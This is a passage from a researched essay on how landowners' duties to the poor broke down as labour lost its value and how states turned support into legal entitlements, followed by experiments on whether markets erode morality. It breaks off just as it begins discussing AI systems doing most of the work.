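Public welfare threatened the arrangement, since a worker with a government pension would need the planter less. In an article on the 1930s, Alston and Ferrie argue that Southern legislators resisted early welfare programmes to keep farm labour cheap and dependent on landlords. The Social Security Act of 1935 excluded farm and domestic workers. Larry DeWitt, a historian at the Social Security Administration, attributed the exclusion mainly to officials' worries about collecting contributions. But Southern relief offices also dropped people from their rolls at cotton-picking time, which had nothing to do with contributions and fits Alston and Ferrie's explanation well.

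Machines picked less than a tenth of the American cotton crop in 1950, about half in 1960 and nearly all of it by 1970. Alston and Ferrie argue that planters then had no economic reason to look after workers or to keep federal welfare out. Planters might even welcome public programmes that would support old workers for them.

Some local officials became harsher. In the autumn of 1962, the supervisors of Leflore County, Mississippi, stopped distributing the federal surplus food that helped about 22,000 people, most of them Black, get through the winter. Their immediate motive was retaliation against a campaign to register Black voters, not mechanisation. But planters who expected to need all those people for the next harvest would have had a strong reason to object.

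Heinicke and Grove found that the South's laws and customs did little to slow the spread of the mechanical cotton picker. They also cite a rival explanation from the economic historian Gavin Wright, that federal farm programmes had displaced tenants. From 1933 the government paid planters to grow less cotton, and many responded by turning sharecroppers off the land. The number of sharecroppers in the South fell by 30 per cent, from about 776,000 in 1930 to 541,000 in 1940, while people still picked almost all the cotton by hand. Many planters had evidently decided that they could hire pickers by the day in autumn without supporting them for the rest of the year, much as English farmers had done a century earlier.

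The workers were also leaving of their own accord. The agricultural economists Willis Peterson and Yoav Kislev argued in 1986 that most hand pickers had gone to better-paid jobs elsewhere and that machines replaced people who were already leaving. If so, paternalism had partly failed to keep workers, which made the machine worth buying, and planters did not simply abandon loyal workers once they had it.

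### Servants in South Gujarat

In South Gujarat, in western India, landowners stopped protecting labourers they still needed. Jan Breman, a Dutch sociologist, studied two villages there in the early 1960s and described the old system in *Patronage and Exploitation* (1974). A landowner lent a young man money for his wedding, and the young man became his *hali*, or farm servant, until he repaid the loan. He seldom could, so he often served for life, and his wife did housework for the same family. The landowner gave them food, some clothes and a place to build a hut, and was supposed to support them when there was no work.

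This system had largely disappeared by the time of Breman's research, although landowners still had plenty of work for labourers. The population had grown, and a landowner could hire someone by the day whenever he wanted. He also cared less about the prestige and local influence that a large following of servants had once brought him, and more about his children's education and his connections in town. Many labourers wanted to be free of the bond as well, but when it ended they lost their claim to food in the slack season. Breman concluded that landowners continued to exploit labourers after they stopped acting as their patrons.

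In his later research, Breman found that sugar cane growers in South Gujarat brought in tens of thousands of migrants for each harvest, while landless people who lived nearby had to look for work elsewhere. Employers found migrants easier to control and could send them home at the end of the season. These migrants were also poor, and they replaced the local poor as a machine had in Kedah.

### Markets, redundancy and threats

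These landowners may have withdrawn their help because they had entered markets that offered a better use for their money and land, because they no longer needed the poor, or because the poor could no longer frighten them. The timing of events helps to separate these causes.

| Place and time | Main product for sale | Need for the local poor | What landowners did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highland coast, about 1800 | Kelp | High | Provided crofts and opposed emigration |
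| Highland coast, 1840s and 1850s | Sheep | Very low | Some gave relief; many evicted people or paid them to leave |
| Kedah, 1972–5 | Rice | High | Kept up gifts, meals and advances, but collected rents earlier |
| Kedah, 1978–80 | Rice | Much lower | Cut gifts, meals and advances |
| Cotton South, 1930s | Cotton | High at picking time | Protected some workers and turned many sharecroppers off the land |
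| Cotton South, 1960s | Cotton | Very low | Largely gave up paternalism |
| South Gujarat, by the early 1960s | Various crops | High, but anyone could do the work | Ended patronage and hired by the day |

Selling to distant markets was not enough to end these obligations. Kelp, rice and cotton were all sold commercially, and landowners tried hardest to keep their workers while those products were making good money. But markets did change the form of the obligations. Landlords in Kedah began to demand rent in advance because double-cropping had made land more valuable and tenants better able to pay. Highland landlords replaced shares in joint farms with crofts to make people work at kelp.

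Kedah provides the strongest evidence that landowners gave less to the poor partly because they no longer needed their labour. Most of the cuts in gifts, meals and advances came within about three years, while the farmers, their religion and the government stayed the same. But the farmers chose to hire machines when people were still willing to do the work. A farmer who felt a stronger duty to his neighbours could have kept relying on their labour for longer, as a few did.

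A falling need for labour does not fully explain why landowners stopped helping the poor. South Gujarat's landowners withdrew their protection even though they depended on labour in general as much as before. Nor did landowners always stop helping as soon as they no longer needed workers. MacLeod of Dunvegan ruined himself helping tenants he had no use for. In the model of patron and client, a patron who gains nothing from his client's work helps only if fear and belief outweigh the cost. MacLeod's belief must have been unusually strong, and few landlords could have afforded to do the same for ten years.

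The poor in these places mostly had little power to threaten landowners, even when landowners needed their labour. A Highland tenant in 1800 could lose his land almost as easily as one in 1850, and a Black sharecropper who threatened a planter risked his life. Because this weakness was constant, it does not explain when landowners changed their behaviour, but it helps explain why they met little resistance. The exception is the threat to stop work, which is effective only when landowners need the labour. The transplanters of Sedaka had lost most of that power, and farmers could take away the rest by hiring outsiders.

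Poor people could still put pressure on those in power when landowners no longer needed their labour. The crofters of the 1880s had rent strikes, votes and sympathetic newspapers, and they won a legal right that their grandparents, whose labour landowners had needed more, never had. Kedah's poor had votes that the ruling party wanted. These protections came from the state rather than from landowners, and Kedah's ruling party gave out its favours very unevenly.

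### How the choice of cases matters

These cases are not a fair sample of landowners who stopped needing labour. The Highland Clearances are famous because so many people lost their homes, and Scott went to Kedah to study conflict between classes. A landlord who quietly let redundant tenants stay on at a low rent would have left much less for historians to write about. Nobody has counted how many landlords did this, so the cases can show that obligations broke down when labour lost its value, but not how likely they were to break down.

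It was also easier for landowners in these places to stop helping because most of the poor had no secure right to land and had somewhere else to go. Highlanders could leave for Canada or Australia, and Black Southerners for cities such as Chicago and Detroit. From 1978, eight heads of household in Sedaka regularly went to Kuala Lumpur, Penang and other cities for building work, and a married man could save M$200 or more in a month or two. Landowners who cut off their workers in these places did not usually have to live among large numbers of starving people. Where the poor could not leave, landowners would have had to spend much longer either feeding them or using force against them.

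## How personal duties became public entitlements

The crofters won secure tenure from Parliament in 1886, decades after their landlords had stopped needing them. Their success fits a rival account of the old duties, in which the duty to support the poor survived after landowners and employers gave it up, because the state took it over and made it a legal right.

In England the state's role began well before the market reforms, when the acts of 1598 and 1601 set up the parish poor rate. In May 1795 magistrates met at Speenhamland in Berkshire to discuss fixing labourers' wages, but instead recommended that parishes top up low wages according to the price of bread. When a gallon loaf (8 pounds 11 ounces) cost a shilling, a man was to have at least 3s a week for himself and 1s 6d each for his wife and children. Each extra penny in the loaf's price added 3d for him and 1d for each of the others.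 A couple with two children would therefore have 7s 6d when the loaf cost 1s, and 9s 6d when it cost 1s 4d. The magistrates kept the subsistence norm but made ratepayers pay for it instead of farmers and dealers.

### Polanyi's double movement

The economic historian Karl Polanyi thought this scheme had degraded labourers and delayed a national labour market. He argued that Parliament created that market with the Poor Law Amendment Act of 1834. The act aimed to refuse able-bodied people any relief outside a workhouse, where conditions had to be worse than those of the poorest independent labourer.

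In *The Great Transformation* (1944), Polanyi pointed out that nobody produces people, land or money for sale, yet a market economy has to treat them as goods. Labour cannot be stored like unsold cloth, so a worker whom nobody hires for a season may starve. He therefore expected the spread of markets to provoke resistance, and he called the two together the "double movement". The resistance included factory acts, trade unions, tariffs and social insurance.

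Karl Polanyi argued that governments planned laissez-faire but later regulated markets without any overall plan. His best evidence was that very different governments passed similar laws. Victorian Britain, Bismarck's Germany, republican France and the Habsburg empire all brought in factory inspection and compensation for injured workers. He concluded that they were responding to the same problems rather than following a shared doctrine.

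Polanyi's theory explains why people wanted protection better than it explains why they got it. Highland tenants in 1850 needed protection as badly as anyone but did not get it. Polanyi also saw fascism as a response to the failures of the market, so his theory does not predict that resistance to the market will help the poor.

British workers first protected themselves through friendly societies and unions. Friendly society members paid in a few pence a week and drew money when they were ill. Strikers risked prosecution for decades after unions became legal, and the strongest unions were those of skilled men, who were hard to replace.

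In 1908 Parliament granted pensions of up to 5s a week to people over seventy with low incomes. They did not have to contribute, but the act excluded anyone who had "habitually failed to work". Flora Thompson, who had worked in a country post office, recalled in *Lark Rise to Candleford* that some old people brought flowers and apples for the girl who handed them the money, as if it were a gift rather than a legal right. Under the National Insurance Act of 1911, a man paid 4d a week, his employer 3d and the state 2d, and he could claim 10s a week when he was ill.

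### Why the rich shared the vote

About three in five British men had the vote by then. In *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?*, the economists Acemoglu and Robinson (2000) argue that the rich conceded it out of fear of revolution, because the poor would not trust a lesser offer. The poor can seriously threaten the rich only now and then, in a slump or after a lost war. The rich can buy them off then, but everyone knows the payments may stop once the danger has passed. Sherborne's cheap wheat lasted only until the harvest. With the vote, the poor can secure help in quiet years too.

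An example with invented numbers shows how the model works. Four-fifths of the people are poor and earn £50 a year, while the rest earn £300, so the average is £100. The rich will accept a tax of up to 40 per cent before they move their wealth out of reach. If the poor could vote, they would tax all incomes at 40 per cent and share the money equally among everyone, which would leave each poor person with £70. A revolution would destroy 48 per cent of the economy and give the poor what remained, or £65 each.

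Suppose the rich keep power and pay the full transfer only in years when a revolution is possible. If *q* is the chance of such a year, a poor person can expect £50 + £20*q* in any future year. Someone who values each year at nine-tenths of the one before, and who is deciding during a dangerous year, gets a weighted average of

0.1 × 70 + 0.9 × (50 + 20*q*) = 52 + 18*q*.

The poor will accept this only if it comes to at least £65, so *q* must be at least 0.72.

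| Chance of a threat in any later year | Poor person's average income without the vote | What the rich must do |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | £55.60 | Extend the vote |
| 50% | £61.00 | Extend the vote |
| 80% | £66.40 | Pay when threatened |

Acemoglu and Robinson argue that the better organised the poor are, the less likely they are to get the vote, because the constant threat of revolt makes the rulers' promise of money believable. They use this to explain Germany, which had Europe's largest socialist party. Bismarck gave workers social insurance in the 1880s, but the country became fully democratic only in 1919.

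In this model, the rich give the poor the vote because the poor can hurt them, even though the rich do not need their labour. The model also assumes that the rich can't take the vote back, which is doubtful. French politicians took it from 2.8 million men in 1850, soon after a revolution had won it for them, and Southern states later took it from most Black Americans.

### The Reform Act of 1832

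Earl Grey, the prime minister who introduced the first big British reform, told the House of Lords in November 1830 that he was "reforming to preserve, and not to overthrow". On its own, the quotation is weak evidence of his motives, since a minister who wanted reform for other reasons might still have used fear to persuade his opponents.

In *Democratization Under the Threat of Revolution*, Aidt and Franck (2015) tested whether the Swing riots helped reformers win seats in Parliament. The riots peaked between the general elections of 1830 and 1831, and the second election was in effect a referendum on reform. Aidt and Franck mapped 2,818 riots and counted those within ten kilometres of each of England's 244 constituencies. Each extra riot within that distance raised the share of seats won by reformers by about half a percentage point. Riots 50 to 75 kilometres away had no clear effect, and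 the riots did not predict the 1830 results, so the rioters had probably not just chosen places that already favoured reform.

The reformers' share of seats rose from 42.9 to 56.6 per cent. Aidt and Franck's main estimate is that the riots alone would have raised it to 48.1 per cent. They call this about half of the increase, though it is closer to two-fifths. Their other methods gave much larger estimates.

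The same economists, Aidt and Franck, found less sign of fear inside Parliament. *What Motivates an Oligarchic Elite to Democratize?* examines the vote of March 1831, which the reform bill survived by 302 to 301. Violence in towns had some influence on MPs, but the rural riots had none. Petitions and peaceful meetings mattered more, and some MPs voted for the bill because their counties would gain seats. The two results are compatible because voters had seen the riots at first hand, while most MPs did not live in the places they represented.

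The rioters got nothing from the 1832 Reform Act. It raised the electorate from 2 or 3 per cent of the English population to between 4 and 6 per cent, and the new voters were mostly middle-class. Two years later, the reformed Parliament passed the harsh new poor law. The rich had shared power because they feared the labourers, and the new voters then helped to cut the labourers' relief.

### Belief, party and war

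Acemoglu and Robinson accept that changing beliefs largely explain why women got the vote. They doubt that beliefs explain why poor men got it, because educated Europeans had all read Rousseau and Paine by the early nineteenth century, yet Sweden and Germany became democratic long after France and Britain.

Other historians have emphasised party competition, especially in 1867, when Benjamin Disraeli's Conservatives passed a wider reform than the one they had just defeated. But the act was a poor way for Disraeli to win votes. It increased the electorate by 145 per cent in the boroughs and by only 45 per cent in the counties, where his party was strongest, and he lost the next election. A more plausible explanation is that both parties expected reform and wanted to control the details.

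War also matters because it brings back the need for ordinary people. Kenneth Scheve and David Stasavage argue in *Taxing the Rich* (2016) that governments imposed very heavy taxes on the rich mainly around the two world wars, because it seemed unfair to conscript poor men while leaving rich men's money alone. The need for soldiers cannot explain why Sweden, which stayed out of the First World War, conceded full democracy in 1918. Fear can explain it, since the concession came under pressure from protests at home and revolutions abroad.

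### Two centuries of social spending

Public support for the poor was already larger than private charity in 1820. The economic historian Lindert, in *Social spending and the welfare state*, finds that private and religious charity nearly always came to less than 1 per cent of national income before 1820. That figure probably leaves out a good deal, such as corn sold below the market price and meals at the farmer's table. The table uses his estimates for Britain up to 2010 and the OECD's figure for 2023. Both cover pensions, health care and other benefits, but not schools.

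| Year | British social spending, % of GDP |
|---|---|
| 1820 | 2.7 |
| 1840 | 1.1 |
| 1880 | 0.9 |
| 1910 | 1.4 |
| 1930 | 2.7 |
| 1950 | 10.9 |
| 1980 | 15.6 |
| 2010 | 22.4 |
| 2023 | 23.0 |

Britain did not return to the share of national income it had spent on the poor in 1820 until about 1930, so the state did not immediately take over as employers withdrew their support. A farm labourer laid off in the winter of 1850 had lost that support before public entitlements were available to replace it.

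The figures are also evidence against the theory that votes lead quickly to redistribution. Spending rose only from 0.85 per cent of GDP in 1870 to 1 per cent in 1900, although Parliament widened the franchise in 1867 and 1884. The new voters got free schools and better labour laws, but the biggest rise in spending came in the 1940s, after a world war and under a Labour government.

Other rich countries followed a similar path. In 17 of the OECD's mostly rich member countries, social spending rose from an average of 7.9 per cent of GDP in 1960 to 17.9 per cent in 2000, according to the organisation's *Social spending*. The OECD's *New Frontiers for Social Policy* (2025) puts the 2024 average across all members at 21 per cent. Much of this money does not go from rich to poor. In the European Union, old-age benefits make up 41.5 per cent of social benefits and health care another 29.7 per cent,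 according to EU Reporter's *EU social benefits expenditure up 7% in 2024*, and people at every income level receive both.

### People who do not work

In 1910 most governments spent more on children than on the old, as we would expect if they supported people only to secure their labour. Italy spent 0.5 per cent of GDP on schools and nothing on public pensions. By 2010, according to Lindert's figures, it was spending 4.7 per cent on schools and 15.4 per cent on the old.

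Pensioners have other advantages. They vote in large numbers, they can point to years of contributions, and their children would otherwise have to help support them. Most younger voters also expect to grow old. A pensioner's own work no longer matters, but the pension system depends on taxes from people who work.

People who have been severely disabled since birth are a harder test, because many have never paid contributions and they are too few to decide elections. Rich countries support them too, but often less generously. In 2025 the main American benefit for disabled people with little or no work record, Supplemental Security Income, paid a single person at most $967 a month, about three-quarters of the official poverty line. The average retired worker received nearly $2,000. The difference suggests that past work and political influence affect how much support people get, even where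 people with neither still get some.

This protection failed badly in Germany, which had the oldest system of social insurance and, in 1930, perhaps the highest social spending in the world as a share of GDP. Between January 1940 and August 1941, the Nazi government gassed about 70,000 patients from asylums and other institutions, after years of propaganda about the cost of their care. Relatives protested, and Bishop Clemens von Galen denounced the killings from the pulpit. Hitler then stopped the gassing programme, but doctors and nurses went on killing patients with drugs and starvation.

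### Oil states

A government with enough oil can fund itself without much work or tax from its citizens. Some of these governments neglect their people, but they vary widely in how much they provide, which suggests that entitlements don't depend only on a government's need for its citizens' work or taxes.

Norway spends 24.1 per cent of GDP on social protection. At the end of 2024, its oil fund held 19.7 trillion kroner, or about 3.5 million kroner for each Norwegian. But Norwegians had the vote and a national insurance system before drillers found a major oilfield there in 1969, and the government still taxes their earnings heavily. Norway therefore shows that oil need not destroy existing entitlements, but it is much weaker evidence about a state that has no use for its people's work.

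Alaska abolished its personal income tax in 1980 and has paid nearly every resident a yearly dividend from its oil fund since 1982. Recipients do not have to work or have contributed. In 1999 the state asked voters whether it could spend some of the fund's earnings on government, and 83 per cent said no.

In Kuwait the state employs about four-fifths of working citizens and does not tax their incomes. In January 2011, as protests spread through the Arab world, the emir announced a gift of 1,000 dinars (about $3,500) to every citizen and free basic food for over a year. He said he was marking national anniversaries, but he may also have been worried about unrest. Foreigners, who make up about two-thirds of the population and do most of the private sector's work, got nothing, because entitlement in Kuwait depends much more on citizenship than on work.

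Teodoro Obiang has ruled Equatorial Guinea since he seized power in 1979, and the country became a large oil producer in the 1990s. Human Rights Watch reported in *Manna from Heaven?* (2017) that health and education each received only 2 or 3 per cent of the budget in 2008 and 2011, while about 80 per cent went on infrastructure. The government did not need most people's work or taxes, and they had no safe way to protest or vote it out.

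Scholars disagree about whether oil makes governments worse, an idea called the resource curse, which some writers on AI have borrowed. In 2001, Michael Ross compared 113 countries over the period from 1971 to 1997 and found that oil exporters tended to be less democratic. He suggested that their rulers could use oil money to keep taxes low, buy support and pay for repression. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo replied in 2011 that oil may have been found in countries that were already badly governed. They tracked individual countries over time, in some cases from as far back as 1800, and found that oil did not generally make them more authoritarian. Jørgen Juel Andersen and Ross answered in 2014 that foreign companies had kept most of the profits until governments took control of their oil in the 1970s, and that the harm to democracy appeared after that.

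Both sides can accept that earlier institutions matter. The contrast between Norway and Equatorial Guinea fits this well, but four places chosen for their differences cannot show how often citizens keep their claims once a government no longer needs them.

### What a legal right adds

A labourer whose farmer stopped selling him cheap corn could complain to the neighbours, whereas someone whose benefit stops today can often go to court. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the US Supreme Court ruled that New York had to give welfare recipients a hearing before ending their payments. Germany's constitutional court went further in 2019, ruling that job centres could cut the basic benefit by 30 per cent for people who refused work, but striking down cuts of 60 per cent or more. The court based the right to a minimum income on human dignity, which people do not have to earn.

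A patron had to decide to help in each bad year, and could quietly decide not to. Once aid is a legal right, the government usually has to keep paying everyone who qualifies unless the legislature changes the law, and then it has to defend the change in public.

Rights also help people to organise. Aidt and Leon-Ablan, in *Can Democratic Reforms Promote Political Activism?*, found that places that gained seats in 1832 later sent Parliament more petitions, partly because local groups became stronger. Modern beneficiaries defend themselves in the same way, with mixed success. In 2024 the British government took a winter heating payment from about 10 million pensioners, and within a year it agreed to restore it to most of them. In 2025 it dropped plans to tighten the main disability benefit after more than 120 of its own MPs objected. It still halved a separate health payment for most new claimants,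 which was easier to cut because few future claimants know that they will be affected.

Governments can still cut or end these entitlements. Lindert describes deep cuts to Dutch disability benefits in the 1990s. In 1996 the US Congress replaced the main cash benefit for poor families with a programme that gives no individual a legal right to benefits. That year, 68 of every 100 poor families with children received cash help, and by 2020 only 21 did. Alaska's governor halved the oil dividend to $1,022 in 2016, and the state's supreme court ruled that residents had no right to the rest unless legislators approved the money each year.

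Inflation can also reduce entitlements without a vote. A single American loses Supplemental Security Income if he has more than $2,000 in savings, a limit that Congress set for 1989 and has not raised since. Governments can also change who qualifies. A 2025 American law requires many adults on Medicaid, the public health insurance for people with low incomes, to work, study or volunteer for 80 hours a month. Since 2024 Kuwait has stripped tens of thousands of people of their citizenship, and with it their claim to most state benefits. Many of them were women who had gained citizenship by marriage.

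## Whether markets weaken moral restraint: the experiments

Public entitlements last only while enough people are willing to pay for them. If buying and selling makes people care less about others, markets may have weakened that willingness as well as the older duties. *Rival Interpretations of Market Society* (Hirschman 1982) contrasts two predictions. Eighteenth-century writers such as Montesquieu expected *doux commerce*, or gentle commerce, to make people more honest and peaceable. Later critics expected markets to weaken trust and obligation. The economist Fred Hirsch argued in 1976 that markets relied on moral habits inherited from earlier societies and were using them up. Hirschman thought both sides were probably right, because regular trade can build trust while also teaching people to calculate.

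Hirschman found the fullest explanation of how commerce improved people in a merchants' handbook first published in 1704. According to the handbook, a merchant learns to be honest and polite because a scandal would damage his credit. Thomas Paine similarly praised commerce for making people useful to one another. Neither argument gives a landowner much reason to be kind to someone who has nothing to sell him and whose opinion he can ignore.

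### Mice, leprosy patients and vaccines

The economists Armin Falk and Nora Szech published the best-known test of the corrosion theory in 2013. They offered people in Bonn €10 to let a surplus laboratory mouse be gassed, and 46 per cent took the money. Other participants bargained in pairs, as buyer and seller, over how to split €20, and the mouse died if they agreed. Of these sellers, 72 per cent were willing to accept €10 or less. Discover's *Markets Make Us Less Moral* puts the figure at 76 per cent for a market with seven buyers and nine sellers.

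But the people who chose alone chose only once, while the pairs bargained for ten rounds, and Falk and Szech counted anyone who gave in during any round. In *Does Market Interaction Erode Moral Values?* (2020), Bartling, Fehr and Özdemir separated the effect of bargaining from that of repetition. They let students in Zurich choose between sharing 20 francs with another student and having the experimenters give 60 francs for a leprosy patient's surgery in India. The table shows how many would give up the donation for 10 francs or less.

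| | One round | Ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Chose alone | 41% | 69% |
| Bargained in a market | 42% | 75% |

Bargaining made no clear difference once the number of rounds was the same. Some of the increase over ten rounds comes from how lapses were counted, since each round gave people another chance to lapse. But the share was still 57 per cent in both versions when the researchers used each person's median choice. They suggest that some people treat one generous choice as permission for a selfish one later. A farmer in a long dearth faced a similar test, because he had to turn down a higher price week after week.

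Ziegler, Romagnoli and Offerman, in *Morals in Multi-Unit Markets* (2024), did find that markets had an effect beyond repetition. Their main experiment involved 381 people in Amsterdam, and each trade cancelled a €1.50 donation for measles vaccines. Over four rounds, 59 per cent of those choosing alone gave up a donation at least once for €1.50 or less. In a market where each person could make only one trade per round, 89 per cent did. The results may differ because the Amsterdam markets had five buyers and five sellers competing with one another, whereas the Zurich students bargained in pairs.

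The effect was even stronger when the researchers removed the limit on how much each person could trade. The least profitable trades left a buyer and seller only 20 cents to share. With limits, 16 or 32 per cent of people, depending on the version, tried to make trades that earned them almost nothing, compared with 83 per cent without limits.

People in the unlimited market judged these trades about as inappropriate as people in the other markets did. Many seem to have traded anyway because they expected someone else to make the trade if they refused. The researchers tested this by telling some traders about an earlier session in which many people had traded, and others about one in which few had. Those who expected more competitors to trade traded more themselves. Trading was just as heavy in groups whose members all had middling moral views, so a few unusually callous people do not explain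 the result.

This helps explain how a farmer could stop selling cheaply without changing his beliefs. When he sold directly to the poor, they benefited from a low price. Once he sold in bulk to dealers, a low price might only have increased a dealer's profit. He could still have sold some corn directly to his neighbours, but he would have had to go out of his way to do it.

Markets do not always overcome people's scruples. Riehm, Fugger and colleagues (2020) tested a broader sample of Germans in a market where trading caused real harm to others. Most participants refused to trade. Many of those who considered trading made their decision depend on what others did.

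In 2023 Christoph Huber and colleagues published a much larger test of whether competition makes people behave less morally. They had 45 research teams each design an experiment, then ran all the designs with more than 18,000 participants in total. On average, competition made behaviour slightly less moral, by less than a tenth of a standard deviation, but the results varied widely between designs.

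Chen and Reinhart, in *Markets and morality* (2024), studied charitable donations by online workers who copied out text. They paid 90 workers for their own accuracy and made another 90 compete for higher pay. In the first group 51 per cent gave, compared with 41 per cent in the second, a gap that could easily be due to chance in groups this small. Among the competitors, 54 per cent of winners gave, compared with 32 per cent of losers.

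### Fines for late parents

A price can also replace an obligation. Gneezy and Rustichini's *A fine is a price* (2000) reports a study of ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, where parents sometimes collected their children late and kept a teacher waiting. Six centres introduced a fine of 10 shekels, less than $3, for parents who were more than ten minutes late. The number of late parents at these centres rose to nearly double, and it did not fall when the fine was dropped.

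Gneezy and Rustichini suggested that parents had felt guilty about imposing on the teacher but came to see the extra time as a cheap service. Carlyle's mill-owner similarly believed he owed his workers nothing once he had paid their wages. If this explanation is right, a community that replaces a duty with a payment may not get the duty back by abolishing the payment.

Ten day-care centres and one small fine are limited evidence for this conclusion. A fine of 500 shekels would surely have made most parents arrive on time. In *Is a Fine Still a Price?*, Metcalf, Satterthwaite and colleagues described the same situation in online surveys and asked people how they would behave. Respondents expected to be late less when there was a fine, and the researchers did not find the change in moral attitudes that Gneezy and Rustichini had proposed. But respondents may not have predicted their own behaviour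 well, and they had no real teacher to face.

### Fairness to strangers

The best evidence for gentle commerce comes from comparing communities that use markets to different degrees. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich and his colleagues ran bargaining games in small societies of hunters, herders and farmers, and in more commercial places. In the ultimatum game, one player offers a stranger part of a sum of money, and if the stranger refuses, neither gets anything. In the dictator game, the stranger cannot refuse, so fear of rejection cannot explain a generous offer.

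In a study published in 2010, the researchers measured each community's use of markets by the share of its food that people bought. People made higher offers in communities that bought more of their food. The difference between communities that bought all their food and those that bought none was between a tenth and a fifth of the whole sum. Followers of a world religion also tended to offer more. Henrich concluded that each side in the old debate was partly right. The comparison cannot show whether trade made people fairer, since communities that treat strangers fairly may also attract more trade.

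Enke (2023), in *Market exposure and human morality*, analysed a catalogue of folklore from 943 pre-industrial peoples. Where tales referred more to trade and money, they also referred more to trust, guilt and shame. They also gave more weight to universal values, such as justice and tolerance, relative to values tied to a group, such as family, homeland and obedience. The pattern held between peoples living less than 100 kilometres apart. The correlations range from 0.18 to 0.38, so differences in the use of markets account for about 3 to 14 per cent of the variation that remained after he adjusted for continent and the amount of folklore.

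Enke also used old trade routes and local ecology to test whether markets affect morality, but he called this evidence tentative. Counting words is a crude way to measure values. For example, a tale about a merchant who betrays a friend's trust would count as a mention of trust.

Agneman and Chevrot-Bianco (2023), in *Market Participation and Moral Decision-Making*, avoided some of these problems by comparing people within the same communities. They asked 543 people in 13 towns and villages in Greenland to roll a die in private and report the number. Players received 10 kroner (about $1.50) for each point they reported, and another participant received the rest of the 60 kroner. If everyone reported honestly, players would receive 35 kroner on average.

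Players reported an average of 39 kroner when nobody mentioned the other participant, and 38.7 when they knew that somebody else would lose but not who. When they knew that the loser lived in their own town or village, the average was 35.1. People who lived mainly on hunting, fishing and shared food did the cheating. Those who bought most of their food reported honestly no matter who would lose. But the two groups may have differed in other ways too, and 61 per cent of those invited did not take part.

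These results fit the history of paternalism better than they first seem to. The old duties were largely duties to neighbours, and at Sherborne the poor of nearby parishes got none of the subsidised wheat. People could become fairer to strangers while losing the sense that they owed their neighbours anything special. The Greenland results show no sign that market life made people less honest with their neighbours, but honesty in this game cost at most 50 kroner, much less than supporting a neighbour through a hungry winter would.

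### The customary price today

The idea of a customary price has survived in wealthy market societies. In 1986 the economists Daniel Kahneman, Jack Knetsch and Richard Thaler published telephone surveys in which residents of Toronto and Vancouver judged whether business decisions were fair.

| What the seller did | Called it unfair |
|---|---|
| Raised the price of snow shovels from $15 to $20 after a snowstorm | 82% |
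| Charged more for peanut butter already in stock when the wholesale price rose | 79% |
| Raised the price of lettuce by as much as its wholesale cost had risen | 21% |
| Raised the rent to cover higher costs, though a tenant on a fixed income would have to move | 25% |

Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler concluded that people think customers have a claim to the usual price and firms to their usual profit. A firm may pass on higher costs, but it should not profit from a shortage. The crowds who set prices in the eighteenth century would probably have agreed that a shop should not charge more for snow shovels after a storm. But most respondents accepted a rent increase that covered a landlord's higher costs, even though it would force a tenant out, so they were defending a fair margin rather than a subsistence norm.

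Living under capitalism does not seem to make people much more tolerant of sellers raising prices when demand is high. In surveys published in 1991, Robert Shiller, Maxim Boycko and Vladimir Korobov asked people in Moscow and New York whether it was fair for flower sellers to charge more on a holiday. About two-thirds in each city said no.

Most American states now have laws against price gouging, meaning sharp price rises in an emergency. After officials declare an emergency, California generally bans increases of more than 10 per cent on food, fuel, rented housing and other essentials, unless the seller's costs have gone up. The shovel seller's increase of 33 per cent would far exceed this limit. After the Los Angeles fires of January 2025, the state's attorney general sent hundreds of warning letters to hotels and landlords, and charged several people with rent gouging.

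The economists Rik Chakraborti and Gavin Roberts found indirect evidence that laws against price gouging made shortages worse early in the Covid pandemic. They used online searches for toilet paper and hand sanitiser as a sign that people could not find them in shops. The study does not show whether poorer customers got more or less than they would have at higher prices.

Reputation can also restrain sellers. Luis Cabral and Lei Xu studied 3M face masks on Amazon from mid-January to mid-March 2020, when the average price was 2.72 times what Amazon had charged in 2019. Established sellers raised their prices, but at the worst of the shortage, sellers who had entered the market after the outbreak charged about twice as much as they did. This fits the merchants' handbook of 1704, since established sellers had more to lose from angry customers.

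Software has made it easier to charge each customer a different price. In December 2025 two consumer groups, Consumer Reports and Groundwork Collaborative, published a test in which volunteers shopped at the same time through the grocery service Instacart. The volunteers saw more than one price for about three-quarters of the items, with differences of up to 23 per cent. Instacart said it had varied the prices at random, without using customers' personal data, and it ended its pricing trials later that month.

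Since November 2025, New York has required many businesses to tell customers when an algorithm has used their personal data to set a price. The following month, it banned landlords from using software that coordinates rents. Since January 2026, California has specifically prohibited companies from using a shared pricing algorithm to fix prices and from pressuring others to follow its recommendations. Pricing software may weaken competition. Stephanie Assad and colleagues found that profit margins at German petrol stations rose after the stations appeared to adopt it, but only at those with local rivals.

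These rules are meant to prevent secret price differences and collusion between sellers. They do not require anyone to keep food or housing affordable for the poor. A grocer who openly charges everyone a price that many cannot afford complies with all of them.

### People with nothing to offer

Most of these studies have little bearing on what the rich owe to people they do not need. The participants were usually students or other ordinary people, and they mostly traded as equals. No participant depended on another for land or work, or had servants to dismiss.

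In the Zurich and Amsterdam experiments, the beneficiaries were leprosy patients in India and children in need of vaccines, who could neither repay the participants nor threaten them. Of the Zurich students who chose alone and only once, 59 per cent chose a patient's surgery over 10 francs. Belief can therefore restrain people who have nothing to fear or gain from those they help, at least when it costs them very little.

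In a study published in 2015, Paul Smeets, Rob Bauer and Uri Gneezy gave €100 each to Dutch bank customers who had at least €1 million, and asked them to divide it with someone on a low income. When the other person could not reject the offer, the millionaires gave away an average of about €71. They gave less when the other person could reject it, so fear of rejection does not explain their generosity.

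The €100 was at most 0.01 per cent of a participant's wealth, and it came from the researchers. Supporting a poor family through a bad year would cost far more, and the family might need help again the next year. The Zurich students' behaviour over ten rounds suggests that many people who help the first time would not keep helping.

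## What follows if AI systems do the work

The Dutch millionaires were generous with €100 that researchers had just given them. If AI systems did most of the work in an economy, the owners of those systems might have to support most of the population permanently out of their own income.

In 1819 David Ricardo, the leading British political economist of his generation, told the House of Commons that machinery did not reduce the demand for labour. Two years later he wrote in a private letter that if machines could do everything workers did, "there would be no demand for labor". Acemoglu and Johnson (2024), in *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson*, think he probably changed his mind because of what was happening to handloom weavers.

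### Weavers and new jobs

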